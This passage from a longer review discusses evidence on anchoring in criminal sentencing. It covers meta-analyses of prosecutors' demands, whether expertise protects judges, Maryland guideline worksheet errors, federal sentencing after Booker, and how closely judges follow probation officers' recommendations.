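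The legal meta-analysis contains 93 results. The average of 0.58 comes from the 56 that compare an anchor with no anchor, and the average of 0.91 comes from the 37 that compare a high anchor with a low one. Much of the research concerns damages, where a plaintiff's claim has an especially large effect. Ten results compare high and low demands by prosecutors, and their average *d* was 0.79.

Studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, so these averages may be too high. Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a standard method that estimates how many results are missing and adds them as mirror images of the unusually strong ones. It added 14 results to each set and lowered the averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. Such corrections are rough when studies differ as much as these do, so the new figures are better treated as a reason for caution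 than as precise estimates.

When Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, gave the shoplifting case to junior lawyers, the standard deviation within each group was about 2.6 months. With that spread, a *d* of 0.62 means sentences are about 1.6 months longer when the prosecutor asks for nine months instead of three. Dividing by the six-month difference between the demands gives an index of about 0.27, close to the 0.29 that Imhoff and Nickolaus found for the prosecution's demand. An index of 0.27 seems a fairer expectation for a new experiment than the 0.31 to 0.42 found in the German studies.

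Anchoring research outside the law gives a similar average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a 2026 meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, collected 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. It found an average Hedges' *g* (*d* with a small correction for sample size) of 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect stayed large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But about 94 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, so the average is weak evidence of the effect's size in any one setting.

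*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, as in the dice experiment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found that anchors moved people less when they carried less information about the answer. But the German experiments found that random numbers had about as much effect as a prosecutor's demand.

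The legal studies as a whole give only weak support to either side. In studies that compared high and low anchors, the average *d* was 0.72 for irrelevant numbers and 1.08 for the demands of a party to the case. In studies with a no-anchor group, the averages barely differed, at 0.52 for irrelevant numbers, 0.57 for a party's demands and 0.59 for clearly relevant numbers. The irrelevant category also includes both the cost of renovating a courtroom, which has nothing to do with the case, and an award from a television show, which a judge might take as a hint about the going rate.

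A 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich compared relevant and irrelevant anchors. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, the irrelevant anchors had no effect. But in one of the meta-analysis's comparisons of high and low anchors, with 44 participants, *d* was 0.74 for the irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for the relevant ones.

Random numbers therefore probably do move legal professionals, but less than the dice experiment suggests. That experiment and the random-number experiment had 91 participants in total, and much larger studies in other fields point to a smaller effect. Doubt about the dice result has little bearing on the effect of prosecutors' demands, which judges have some reason to take seriously, but it does matter for explaining that effect. If a number has to seem informative before it moves people much, more of the effect comes from judges treating the demand as advice, and some of that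 may be sensible.

It is also unclear whether an extreme demand works better than a moderate one. In the legal studies, medium-sized anchors had the largest effects, though the differences could be due to chance. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that more extreme anchors had larger effects. It better isolates the effect of the number because it varied the anchors within one experiment, while the legal comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways. But it did not involve a lawyer who could lose credibility by asking for too much.

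### Does expertise protect a judge?

Englich and her colleagues repeatedly concluded that expertise does not protect against the influence of suggested numbers. The computer science student's demand influenced experienced judges and law students to similar degrees. In the 2005 experiment, participants with experience in criminal law were swayed about as much as those without it. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* also found that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

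These comparisons are too small to support a claim of no difference. The 2001 paper compared 16 judges with 44 law students, and *d* was 0.92 for the judges and 0.58 for the students. Taken at face value, the judges were more influenced, but with so few of them the true order could be the reverse. Splitting the 42 participants of the 2005 experiment by experience and then by anchor leaves about ten people in each group, so the comparison could miss a difference even if experience halved the effect.

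In a larger comparison, Englich and Soder gave the shoplifting case to 163 people, some of them recently qualified junior lawyers and the others students of subjects other than law. Participants first spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives, to put them in that mood. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either 3 or 9 months and a defence demand of 1 month.

| Group and mood | Average sentence after a demand of 3 months | Average sentence after a demand of 9 months | Difference |
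|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, sad | 4.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Junior lawyers, happy | 5.4 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Other students, sad | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Other students, happy | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The lawyers moved toward the demand in either mood, while the happy students hardly moved. Englich and Soder argue that happy people think less thoroughly, so the happy students looked for fewer facts that fitted the anchor, and that mood affects experts' thinking less. Their explanation depends on selective accessibility, which has since failed several tests, and the difference in how mood affected the two groups barely reached statistical significance. The experiment shows more clearly that legal training did not weaken the anchoring effect. But these lawyers were beginners, so it shows little about judges with twenty years of experience.

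The legal meta-analysis compares far more people, 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. Anchors moved the professionals a little less. Their average *d* was 0.49 against 0.64 for laypeople in studies with a no-anchor group, and 0.84 against 0.94 in studies comparing high and low anchors. Neither difference was statistically significant. The professional category also includes 244 law students, and professionals and laypeople usually worked on different cases, so other differences between the studies could have caused the gap or hidden a larger one.

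Research outside legal settings offers more evidence that expertise reduces anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, listed knowledge among the factors that reduce the effect, although the published abstract no longer mentions it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found smaller effects among people who thought they knew more about the subject. Because knowledge was not randomly assigned, the more knowledgeable participants may also have differed in other ways.

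*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* avoided this problem by making some participants experts in a perceptual estimation task and leaving the others as novices. The experts anchored less in both preregistered experiments. This is good evidence that expertise can protect people from anchoring, at least when it makes them better at the specific estimate they have to give.

Sentencing experience may not narrow the range of values that seem plausible. Someone learning to estimate a physical quantity can narrow that range with enough practice by comparing each guess with the right answer. A judge gets no such correction, and years of sentencing did not bring the German judges close to agreement on the rape case. A judge may know the law and the typical offender extremely well and still find anything from one to three years acceptable, and a suggested number can influence the sentence most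 within that range.

On this reading, the laboratory and court results are compatible. Legal professionals probably anchor somewhat less than laypeople, with a reduction of between a tenth and a quarter on the best available estimates. Expertise can give some protection against anchoring, but the experiments found little or no protection for judges choosing a prison term.

The one clear effect of expertise in the German studies was greater confidence. On a nine-point scale, Englich and Soder's junior lawyers rated their certainty about the sentence at 6.4 on average, while the other students rated theirs at 4.8. In the 2005 experiment, participants with experience of criminal cases also felt surer of their decisions than those without it, but their confidence was unrelated to how far the prosecutor's demand had moved them. A judge's certainty that a demand had no influence is therefore not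 reliable evidence that it had none.

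## Do guideline ranges change the sentences that real courts impose?

Sentences in real courts rise and fall with guideline ranges, but they might do so even if no judge looked at the guidelines. Judges and the people who write guidelines often want long sentences for the same crimes, and for the same reasons. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, give the example of crack cocaine. Public alarm about violence leads a legislature to raise the recommended sentence for possession, while judges who see more of these cases independently decide to punish them more harshly. The recommendations and the sentences rise together, although neither has influenced the other.

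Isolating the influence of the range would require changing it at random while keeping the case the same, as the German experimenters did with the prosecutor's demand. No court would allow this with real defendants, but in Maryland clerical mistakes changed about one in ten ranges.

### Maryland's faulty worksheets

Maryland's guidelines have always been advisory. Before sentencing, a prosecutor, probation agent or defence lawyer scores the offence and the defendant's record on a paper worksheet, looks up the scores in a table, and writes down the lowest and highest recommended sentences. Both sides should agree on the worksheet before it reaches the judge, who writes the actual sentence on it and signs it. Maryland law does not require judges to justify a sentence outside the range, and more than half of sentences fall outside it.

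Bushway and colleagues studied 17,052 sentences that Maryland's circuit courts gave to men aged 18 to 35 between July 2001 and 2004, all for a single criminal count. They used a computer to recalculate each guideline range from the facts and scores on the worksheet. When the result differed from the worksheet's range, two interns at the state's sentencing commission checked the original paper form, because some discrepancies were typing errors made in the commission's database after the judge's decision. The commission's director then reviewed a random 100 of the remaining errors. He disagreed about 11, and another 20 were impossible to settle, so the researchers tightened their criteria.

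About 10 percent of the worksheets, 1,714 in all, had a real error. In 1,588 of them, someone had copied the wrong figures from the table. Slightly more than half of the errors made the recommendation too high, by an average of 27 months, and the others made it too low, by an average of 18 months. A few huge mistakes raise both averages, so the medians are lower, at 12 and 11 months. The average correct recommendation was 45 months.

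Bushway and colleagues took the midpoint of each range as the recommendation and separated the part that was right from the part that was wrong:

sentence in days = A × correct months + H × months wrongly added − L × months wrongly left out + other factors

The correct months are the midpoint the worksheet should have shown. The other factors include the court, the date, the defendant's age and race, and whether there was a plea bargain. If judges ignored the worksheets, or if someone always caught the mistakes in time, H and L would be zero. If sentences tracked the ranges only because judges followed the number on the form, H and L would be as large as A.

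| Type of crime | Cases | Cases with errors | Days added per correct month (A) | Days added per month wrongly added (H) | Days removed per month wrongly left out (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 9,983 | 1,236 | 11.8 (2.5) | 6.1 (1.0) | 6.7 (3.1) |
| Violent | 4,630 | 226 | 21.5 (1.6) | 12.6 (2.5) | 21.7 (1.2) |
| Property | 2,439 | 252 | 13.0 (0.9) | 0.5 (1.3) | 2.1 (6.3) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Dividing H and L by 30.4, the number of days in an average month, gives the pass-through. In drug cases it was 0.20 for months wrongly added and 0.22 for months wrongly left out. The corresponding figures were 0.41 and 0.71 in violent cases, and 0.02 and 0.07 in property cases, where neither is distinguishable from zero.

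Dividing the figures for correct months in the same way gives 0.39, 0.71 and 0.43, but these don't measure pass-through alone, because they also reflect agreement between judges and guideline writers. A researcher with no errors to study would have had only these figures, and treating them as the guidelines' influence would have roughly doubled the true estimate in drug cases.

The earlier weighted average of a judge's own estimate and the recommendation can separate the recommendation's influence from the judge's agreement with it. If judges in drug cases give the worksheet a weight of 0.20, their own estimates have the remaining 0.80. Sentences rise by 0.39 months for each extra month in the correct recommendation, so the judges' own estimates must rise by (0.39 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.24 months. Without worksheets, these judges would still have given longer sentences where the guidelines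 recommend them, but the differences between sentences would have been smaller.

The average worksheet error in a drug case was about 25 months and changed the sentence by about five months. In violent cases, the worksheets that were too low were off by 22 months on average, which shortened the sentence by about 16 months. Parole seems to have reduced the effect on time served. In the 8,184 sentences for which Bushway and colleagues had data on time served, each month wrongly added in a drug case led to about three extra days in prison, and they detected no effect for violent or property crimes.

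The errors in the recommended months had nothing to do with the defendant or the crime. When they changed a sentence, the recommendation caused a wrong decision, at least compared with what the same judge would have decided with a correct worksheet. It was still reasonable for judges to give the worksheet some weight, since a form that is right nine times out of ten deserves it. Maryland judges probably didn't follow the recommendation out of fear of reversal, because they did not have to defend a sentence outside the range. Some may have followed it out of respect for the commission.

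### Familiar crimes and violent crimes

Bushway and colleagues attribute the property result to familiarity. Many circuit judges used to sit in the lower district courts, where property crimes make up much of the work, so they may already have a firm idea of the right sentence. If so, experience protected these judges from anchoring, although researchers found no such protection in the German experiments.

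The evidence for this is mixed. For a typical drug offence, the same court had already sentenced an average of 297 similar cases that year, against 13 for violent offences and 10 for property offences. If a court's recent experience were what mattered, mistakes should have had the least effect in drug cases. Bushway and colleagues also tested whether mistakes had less effect for offences that a court saw more often, and the results did not consistently support this.

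Another possibility is that people catch some kinds of mistake more easily. The table for violent crimes has 120 cells and requires an extra scoring step, while the property table has 48 cells. Anyone who spots a wrong range can correct for it, whatever their experience of sentencing. Large mistakes should be easier to spot than small ones, so each further month of error should affect the sentence less. In drug cases, the estimated effect of each further month shrinks when months were wrongly added and grows when they were wrongly left out, but neither pattern is statistically reliable.

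The property result is also less certain than it looks. For months wrongly added, the 95 percent confidence interval for pass-through runs from about −0.07 to 0.10, which is good evidence of a weaker effect than in drug cases. For months wrongly left out, the interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.47, which is compatible with no effect or with one twice as strong as in drug cases.

In violent cases, judges seemed to accept mistakes in the defendant's favour in full and to discount mistakes against the defendant by about half. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) emphasise this asymmetry in the version of the study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. But it disappears among defendants who pleaded guilty, for whom a month wrongly added to the range lengthened the sentence by 14.2 days and a month wrongly left out shortened it by 13.9. The asymmetry depends on very few people, since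 only about 35 of the violent cases with a range that was too low did not end in a plea bargain.

In violent cases, lenient mistakes helped Black men less than other men. A month wrongly left out of the recommendation took about 21 days off a Black man's sentence, compared with about 30 days for other men. This was the only statistically significant racial difference among six such comparisons of sentence length, so it could be due to chance.

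### Could the lawyers have written the errors on purpose?

The two lawyers may sometimes agree on a sentence and then fill in a range to match it. The judge would then appear to follow an error in the worksheet, when the agreed sentence had actually caused the error. There is some reason to suspect this, because nearly 80 percent of the cases with a range that was too high ended in a plea bargain, compared with about 70 percent of the cases with a correct range.

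If plea bargaining explained the results, mistakes should have appeared to affect sentences most in plea-bargained cases. In drug cases, mistakes had slightly less effect among pleas. Each month wrongly added changed the sentence by 4.3 days, and each month wrongly left out changed it by 6.5 days. In violent cases, months wrongly left out had much less effect among pleas, and months wrongly added had slightly more. Prosecutors who filled in the worksheets showed no clear tendency to overstate the range.

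Bushway and colleagues repeated their analysis with invented errors. They picked 1,752 correct worksheets at random, labelled them too high or too low, and arbitrarily divided each recommendation into a "correct" part and a "mistaken" part. Sentences followed the "mistaken" months about as closely as the "correct" ones, as expected, because the worksheets contained no real mistakes. In drug cases, sentences followed the real mistakes only about half as closely. This weaker link is hard to reconcile with widespread bargaining, because a range that lawyers chose to fit an agreed sentence should match that sentence at least as well as an ordinary range would.

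The drug estimate of about 0.2 may be slightly high. A few bargained errors may remain in the data, and they would inflate the estimated pass-through. Any correct worksheets that the researchers counted as wrong would also inflate it, because judges follow correct recommendations more closely. The estimate is still some of the best available evidence that a recommendation changes real sentences.

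### Federal judges after *Booker*

The evidence on the federal guidelines consists largely of trends and is harder to interpret. These guidelines were mandatory until *United States v. Booker*. The jury's findings allowed a sentence of up to 262 months for Freddie Booker, but the judge found further facts alone, under a lower standard of proof, and imposed 360 months. The Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines of this kind violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the federal guidelines advisory.

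Bennett (2014), a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, argues in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases in Federal Sentencing* that judges hardly used their new freedom to depart from the guidelines. The average federal sentence was 49 months both when the guidelines were binding (June 1996 to April 2003) and when they were not (December 2007 to September 2011). Many judges had complained about the guidelines for years, so Bennett concludes that anchoring held them to the range against their wishes. Judges read the range before they read about the defendant's life, an order he would reverse, and by 2014 about three-quarters of them had never worked without guidelines.

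Comparisons that start in the late 1990s understate the change, because judges already had some room to depart from the range then. Congress restricted that room in 2003, and in the following 14 months judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 5.7 percent of cases. From 2007 to 2011, they did so in 17.4 percent. Over the same years, the average sentence went from six months below the average guideline minimum to ten months below it. The guidelines lost some of their influence, though less than many people had expected.

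In the latest figures, for the year to September 2025, 51.5 percent of 66,036 federal sentences were within the guideline range, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Another 25.2 percent were below it with the prosecution's support, 18.6 percent were below it without that support, and 4.8 percent were above it. The share within the range fell from 48.6 percent in 2016 to 41.9 percent in 2022, then recovered.

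The rate at which judges follow the guidelines depends on which sentences and cases are counted. Judges stayed within the range in 51.5 percent of all cases, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission also reports that 68.8 percent of sentences were "under the Guidelines Manual", which includes sentences outside the range for reasons that the manual recognised. Immigration cases, more than a third of the total, also raise the average. Judges stayed within the range in 69.8 percent of immigration cases but in only 29.0 percent of drug trafficking cases. Without immigration cases, the overall rate falls to about 40 percent.

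Like any concurrence rate, these percentages do not measure influence and can even hide it. Suppose a judge would have chosen 20 months but imposes 40 because the range is 51 to 63. In the statistics, this counts as a sentence below the range, even though the range doubled it.

All of these sentences predate the November 2025 edition of the manual, which dropped departures. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Episode 36* (2025) explains that this removed one step from the sentencing procedure. Judges still begin by calculating the range, so any anchoring from seeing it first should continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

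### Anchoring, appeals or agreement

Appeal rules give federal judges a reason to stay near the range. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Later that year, in *Gall v. United States*, it said they may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable and must defer to the sentencing judge in either case. A judge who goes far outside the range still needs a correspondingly strong justification. Some appeals courts also accept a shorter explanation for a sentence within the range. One of them, the D.C. Circuit, observed that judges are more likely to stay within the range to avoid closer scrutiny.

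The Supreme Court has treated this influence as deliberate. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), it described federal procedure as intended to make the guidelines "the lodestone of sentencing". The Court held that a judge had violated the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing punishment by using a harsher range than the one in force at the time of the crime, even though the range was not binding. *Peugh* also describes sentences as "anchored by the Guidelines", meaning that the law tells judges to use the guidelines as a benchmark. Bennett quotes another judge, Guido Calabresi, who warned that using this benchmark properly is different from giving the range too much weight merely because it supplies the first numbers.

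Judges may also stay within the range because they think it is right. The legal scholar Ryan Scott had argued that this explains some sentences, and Bennett concedes the point but cites widespread discontent with the guidelines. In a 2010 survey of federal judges, only 22 percent strongly agreed that the guidelines had made sentencing fairer. That figure excludes judges who agreed less strongly, and a judge who objects to particular rules may still find most of the ranges acceptable.

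Recent sentences suggest that judges are more likely to follow a guideline range when they agree with it. In the year to September 2025, judges used their discretion under *Booker* to go outside the range in 57.1 percent of child pornography cases and 14.2 percent of immigration cases. Anchoring alone does not predict such a gap, since judges calculate the range first in both types of case. The gap is easier to explain if judges consider some ranges much fairer than others, though prosecutors supported some of these sentences and the cases differ in other ways.

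Appeal rules cannot fully explain how often judges sentence within the guideline range. The Southern and Northern Districts of Georgia answer to the same appeals court, yet judges stayed within the range in 75.0 percent of cases in the Southern District and 35.1 percent in the Northern District. The mix of crimes, the prosecutors' policies and the judges' own views could all contribute to the difference.

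Maryland provides better evidence for anchoring than the federal trends do, because worksheet errors changed sentences there without comparable pressure from appeals courts. Federal judges are probably anchored too, but the stable federal average does not show that anchoring is the main reason they stay near the range. Appeal rules and judges' agreement with the range would also keep the average stable.

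### Sentences with and without guidelines

Alabama had no sentencing guidelines until 2006, when it introduced voluntary ones for some crimes. Judges had to fill in a worksheet but could ignore the result, and defendants generally could not appeal over it. In 2013, the guidelines became presumptive for many nonviolent crimes, so judges needed a recognised aggravating or mitigating reason to depart from them.

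Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, analysed all 221,934 sentences that 355 Alabama judges gave between 2002 and 2015. They compared how sentences changed for crimes that the guidelines covered and for other crimes. The average sentence fell by about seven months when the voluntary guidelines were introduced. When the guidelines became presumptive, the average fell by almost two years, and the judges who had been harshest changed the most.

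Differences between judges also shrank, and the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants narrowed by around eight to twelve months. The presumptive guidelines reduced disparity more than the voluntary ones, whose effects were modest and in some cases statistically uncertain. The comparison assumes that sentences for covered and uncovered crimes would otherwise have followed similar trends. One of the three researchers, Joseph Colquitt, chaired the commission responsible for the guidelines. Still, the larger response to presumptive guidelines suggests that legal force adds to any influence a suggested number has by itself.

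In a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Sam Merchant compared federal sentences imposed with and without guidelines for the same kinds of crime. Some federal felonies have no specific guideline. Many are state crimes, such as child abuse, that federal courts handle because they took place on tribal land or a military base. Section 2X5.1 of the guidelines tells judges to use the guideline for the most similar crime or, if none is similar enough, to sentence without one. Merchant collected 434 cases under this section from fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Judges differed on whether to use a guideline for the same offence, sometimes within the same state.

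| Crime | Cases with a guideline | Cases without | Average with a guideline (months) | Average without (months) | Median with a guideline (months) | Median without (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical child abuse | 27 | 14 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 12 | 24 |
| Child endangerment | 14 | 29 | 16.1 | 8.7 | 3 | Probation |
| Child neglect | 4 | 4 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 48 |
| Repeated impaired driving | 6 | 24 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 15 | 12 |

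Merchant concludes that judges tend to be harsher without guidelines. Average sentences were longer without guidelines in three of the four categories, but median sentences were longer only for physical abuse. A few extreme sentences account for much of the difference. Two drivers received ten years each without a guideline, and leaving them out lowers the average for drivers sentenced without one from 21.8 months to about 13. Child endangerment appears to be the exception largely because of a single ten-year sentence, without which the guideline average would be about 8 months.

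The evidence that sentences vary more without guidelines is stronger, though it still rests on few cases. Two fathers whose babies had died pleaded guilty to negligently putting them at risk, and judges who used no guideline sentenced one to 24 months and the other to 180. Merchant graded physical abuse cases by severity and found that sentences under a guideline mostly rose with severity, while sentences without one followed no clear pattern. However, most combinations of severity and criminal record contained only one or two cases.

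The main weakness is that the guidelines were not assigned at random. Judges used one more readily when the facts resembled an ordinary assault, and the physical abuse cases without a guideline were somewhat more severe on average. In impaired driving, the cases with a guideline were more severe. All six involved an accident, some of them fatal, while almost none of the others involved an injury, so the averages understate how harsh some of the sentences without a guideline were.

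Plea bargaining is also a more serious problem here than in Maryland. Merchant describes lawyers who agree on a sentence and then construct a guideline calculation to produce it. In 63 percent of the physical abuse cases with a guideline, the plea agreement named the guideline, and the judge used it every time. If the lawyers had already settled on a short sentence, the guideline did not cause it. The comparison therefore shows how inconsistent sentences can be without guidelines, but not how much guidelines would have changed them.

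### More consistent, but not always more accurate

A guideline can bring judges' sentences closer together while also adding its own errors to them. In the earlier example, two judges would give the same burglar 16 and 28 months but impose 20 and 26, because both give a guideline figure of 24 months a weight of 0.5. If a clerk copies 36 months onto the worksheet by mistake, they impose 26 and 32. The guideline still halves the gap between them, from twelve months to six, but both sentences are now six months longer than they would have been with the correct figure, which is half of the clerk's twelve-month error.

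In Maryland's drug cases, worksheet mistakes changed sentences by an average of about 19 days across all defendants. That may be a small drawback if judges would otherwise differ by many months. But the mistakes affected only the one defendant in eight whose worksheet was wrong, and who might have received a sentence about five months longer or shorter than someone with the same crime and record.

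Copying mistakes of this kind create differences between similar defendants, which a careful audit can find. An audit that looks for such differences would miss a table that is too harsh for everyone. Every judge who gives that table some weight will impose longer sentences, and measured disparity will still fall.

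## Do presentence recommendations steer judges or predict them?

A probation officer's recommendation, unlike a guideline table, concerns a particular defendant, and the officer usually knows most of what the judge will know about the case. Judges and officers can therefore agree often even if the recommendation has no effect on the sentence.

In *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons* (1981), Ebbesen and Konečni coded more than 400 sentencing hearings and over 1,000 court files from 1976 and 1977 in San Diego County. The severity of the felony and the offender's record influenced the probation officer's recommendation, which appeared to determine the sentence. The lawyers' arguments at the hearing seemed to make little difference.

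### How often officers and judges agree

The best-known rates of agreement between recommendations and sentences come from the 1960s. *Some Factors in Sentencing Policy* (Carter and Wilkins, 1967) compared the two in California's state courts and in the federal courts. Later figures vary more. *The Impact of Presentence Investigations on Plea Bargained Dispositions in Kings County* (Enright, 1987) examined felony cases in Brooklyn. Campbell, McCoy and Osigweh studied a district in Iowa (*Federal Probation*, 1990), and *The Influence of Probation Officer Recommendations on Actual Sentencing Decisions* (Zielke, 1994) reviewed results from other places.

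| Place and period | Recommendation | Share that judges followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California superior courts, 1959–65 | Probation | 96–97% | Carter and Wilkins |
| California superior courts, 1959–65 | No probation | 79–87% | Carter and Wilkins |
| Federal courts, fiscal year 1964 | Probation | 94% | Carter and Wilkins |
| Federal courts, fiscal year 1964 | No probation | 80% | Carter and Wilkins |
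| Washington State, 1968–69 | Probation | 72% | Zielke |
| Montreal, study from 1974 | Any sentence | 50% | Zielke |
| Southeastern Iowa, 1979–80 | Custody for repeat offenders | 56% | Campbell and colleagues |
| Brooklyn, 1979 | Custody or no custody | 88% | Enright |
| Brooklyn, 1979 | Exact type of sentence | 69% | Enright |

Federal officers and judges agreed about probation in 87 percent of 14,559 cases in 1964. Since roughly half the cases went each way, they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time by chance. The agreement rate also depends on how finely sentences are divided into categories. In Brooklyn, it falls from 88 to 69 percent when fines and probation count as different results.

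### Three explanations for the same rate

Probation officers may influence judges, or they may guess what the judge will do and recommend that, perhaps because a rejected recommendation looks like a mistake. Or officers and judges may respond separately to the same facts, including a plea deal that had largely settled the sentence before the officer started work.

Each row below describes an invented court that hears 100 cases. All three have a concurrence rate of 85 percent but would respond differently to two experiments.

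| How the court works | Usual agreement | Agreement if the judge cannot see the recommendation | Agreement if the officer does not know who the judge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer influences the judge | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| The officer guesses what the judge will do | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Both respond to the same facts and plea deal | 85 | 85 | 85 |

In the first court, the judge would have chosen the recommended sentence anyway in 60 cases, and the recommendation changes the sentence in 25 more. In the other two courts, the recommendation doesn't change any sentences. A real court probably combines all three patterns, so it is useful to estimate how many of its cases fit each one.

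### Guesses, shared facts and plea deals

Carter and Wilkins tested whether probation officers in the federal court in Northern California guessed what each judge wanted and recommended that. Officers who did so should recommend prison more often to harsh judges. The share of recommendations for probation ranged from 52 to 73 percent across nine judges. This spread was not statistically significant, so Carter and Wilkins inferred that there was little guessing. But none of these judges had a reputation for being harsh or lenient, so an officer who wanted to please them had little reason to treat them differently.

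Differences between courts could more easily reflect officers' guesses about what judges want. In one federal district that used probation for 78 percent of defendants, officers recommended it in about three cases out of four. In another that used it for 36 percent, they recommended it in about one case out of three. Judges in both districts accepted at least 93 percent of the probation recommendations. Officers may have learned what their local judges wanted, although the two districts may also have had different kinds of defendants. O'Leary cites more direct evidence from John Rosecrance, a former probation officer who interviewed other officers. Rosecrance's 1985 article described how officers responded to cues from judges, prosecutors and their own supervisors when making recommendations.

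As evidence for the shared-facts explanation, Carter and Wilkins ranked 28 characteristics of 500 offenders by how strongly each was related to the recommendation, and again by how strongly it was related to the sentence. The two rankings correlated at 0.90, with prior record, offence and custody before sentencing near the top of both. One would expect this if officers and judges weighed the same facts in the same way, but also if judges simply copied the officers, because the sentences would then reflect the officers' priorities.

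Plea deals are easier to study, because the court promises a sentence before the officer recommends one. Enright reviews a 1979 study by Kingsnorth and Rizzo of 302 guilty pleas in an unnamed Californian city. In 126 cases, the court had promised not to impose state prison, and the recommendation matched the sentence in all but three. Kingsnorth and Rizzo concluded that officers tailored their recommendations to the deals. However, recommendations still matched sentences in 90 percent of the 176 cases without such a promise. Enright argues that the correct figure is about 98 percent, because Kingsnorth and Rizzo misclassified 13 recommendations.

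Enright's sample contained 283 Brooklyn defendants who had pleaded guilty in return for a promised sentence. In 83 percent of these cases, according to the file, the officer had learned of the promise. But among the 248 defendants for whom the law did not require custody, officers disagreed with the promise on whether to impose it in 39 cases. In 28 of those, the officer wanted custody where the judge had promised none.

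Thirty-seven of the disagreements between promise and recommendation reached sentencing. The judge kept the promise in 25 and followed the officer in 12. The judge followed the officer in 6 of the 24 cases where the officer recommended custody despite a promise of none, and in 6 of the 13 where the officer recommended against promised custody. A judge who adds custody to a deal risks losing the guilty plea, because the defendant can withdraw it, whereas few defendants object to a lighter sentence.

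The recommendation therefore overturned a promise about custody in at most 12 of the 235 cases that reached sentencing, or 5 percent, even though the concurrence rate was 88 percent. It may have mattered more for smaller changes, such as adding a fine or drug treatment. Judges changed or cancelled 55 of the 248 promises, and Enright attributes 47 of these changes to the presentence report. That figure is probably somewhat high, because he arrived at it by reading the files and interviewing some of the people involved, and he had been a probation officer for more than ten years.

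Enright also ran a path analysis, a set of regressions arranged in a causal order that the researcher assumes. In that analysis, the recommendation was the best single predictor of the sentence. In a simple count, though, the promise matched the exact type of sentence in 78 percent of cases and the recommendation in 69 percent. The results may differ because the path analysis graded sentences by severity, which gives some credit for near misses. The path analysis can't show that the recommendation caused the sentence, because an officer who knows the file and the deal can predict the outcome without affecting it. The promise and the defendant's custody status together accounted for 41 percent of the variation in recommendations.

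### Does the sentence depend on the officer?

If probation officers only predict sentences, a defendant's sentence should not depend on which officer writes the report. Among 19 officers in Northern California, the share of recommendations that favoured probation over prison ranged from 40 to 89 percent. Judges accepted more than 90 percent of the recommendations for probation, so defendants with lenient officers must have received probation more often. Carter and Wilkins could find no ready explanation except that judges followed the officers. Differences between the officers' cases could also explain the pattern, because the office assigned cases partly by geography, and an officer in San Francisco may have seen different crimes from one on the rural north coast.

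The strongest older evidence comes from Walsh (1985), in *The Role of the Probation Officer in the Sentencing Process*. According to Zielke, the sample was 416 felony cases that 31 officers handled in a metropolitan county in Ohio between 1978 and 1981. Walsh scored every sentence on one severity scale, on which a day in the county jail counted for one point and a year of probation for ten. Recommendations accounted for 83 percent of the variation in severity, and 65 percent after Walsh removed the effects of prior record and the seriousness of the crime.

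Those percentages do not show how much recommendations change sentences, because an officer who always guessed the sentence correctly would account for 100 percent of the variation without influencing any judge. Better evidence of influence is that liberal and conservative officers made different recommendations, as did male and female officers, and the actual sentences differed in the same ways. A judge's own view of a burglary should not depend on the politics of the person who wrote the report, so Walsh concludes that officers independently influence sentences.

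That conclusion holds only if the liberal and conservative officers had similar cases. Assigning cases to officers at random would ensure this, apart from chance differences. Even then, the result would combine the effects of the recommended sentence and the rest of the officer's report.

### What later regressions add

More recent studies use regression to compare defendants with similar recorded circumstances. Freiburger and Hilinski (2011), in *Probation Officers' Recommendations and Final Sentencing Outcomes*, again found a high level of agreement. When judges departed from the recommendation, they were usually harsher than the officer, whereas in the 1960s figures the officers tended to be harsher. Defendants' race was also more directly related to the sentence than to the recommendation, which it affected through income and education. These judges were therefore not simply copying the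 officers, or race would have had no separate relationship with the sentence.

Leiber and co-authors studied 920 sentences in Iowa from 2003 and 2004 in *Sentencing Recommendations by Probation Officers and Judges* (2017). Recommendations and sentences were again correlated. The defendant's gender was related to the sentence both directly and through the recommendation. The court did not generally use statistical risk scores at the time, so a score seen by both officers and judges cannot explain the correlation. However, the data did not distinguish between types of plea bargain, and deals that fixed the sentence could have produced the correlation.

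A regression can control only for recorded facts, not for those that the officer and the judge both noticed but nobody coded, such as how badly a burglary frightened the victim. Such facts can lead the judge to agree with the officer even when the recommendation has no influence. In Maryland's drug cases, mistaking this kind of agreement for influence would have roughly doubled the estimated influence, though the overstatement may be larger or smaller for probation officers' recommendations.

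### Hiding the recommendation from the judge

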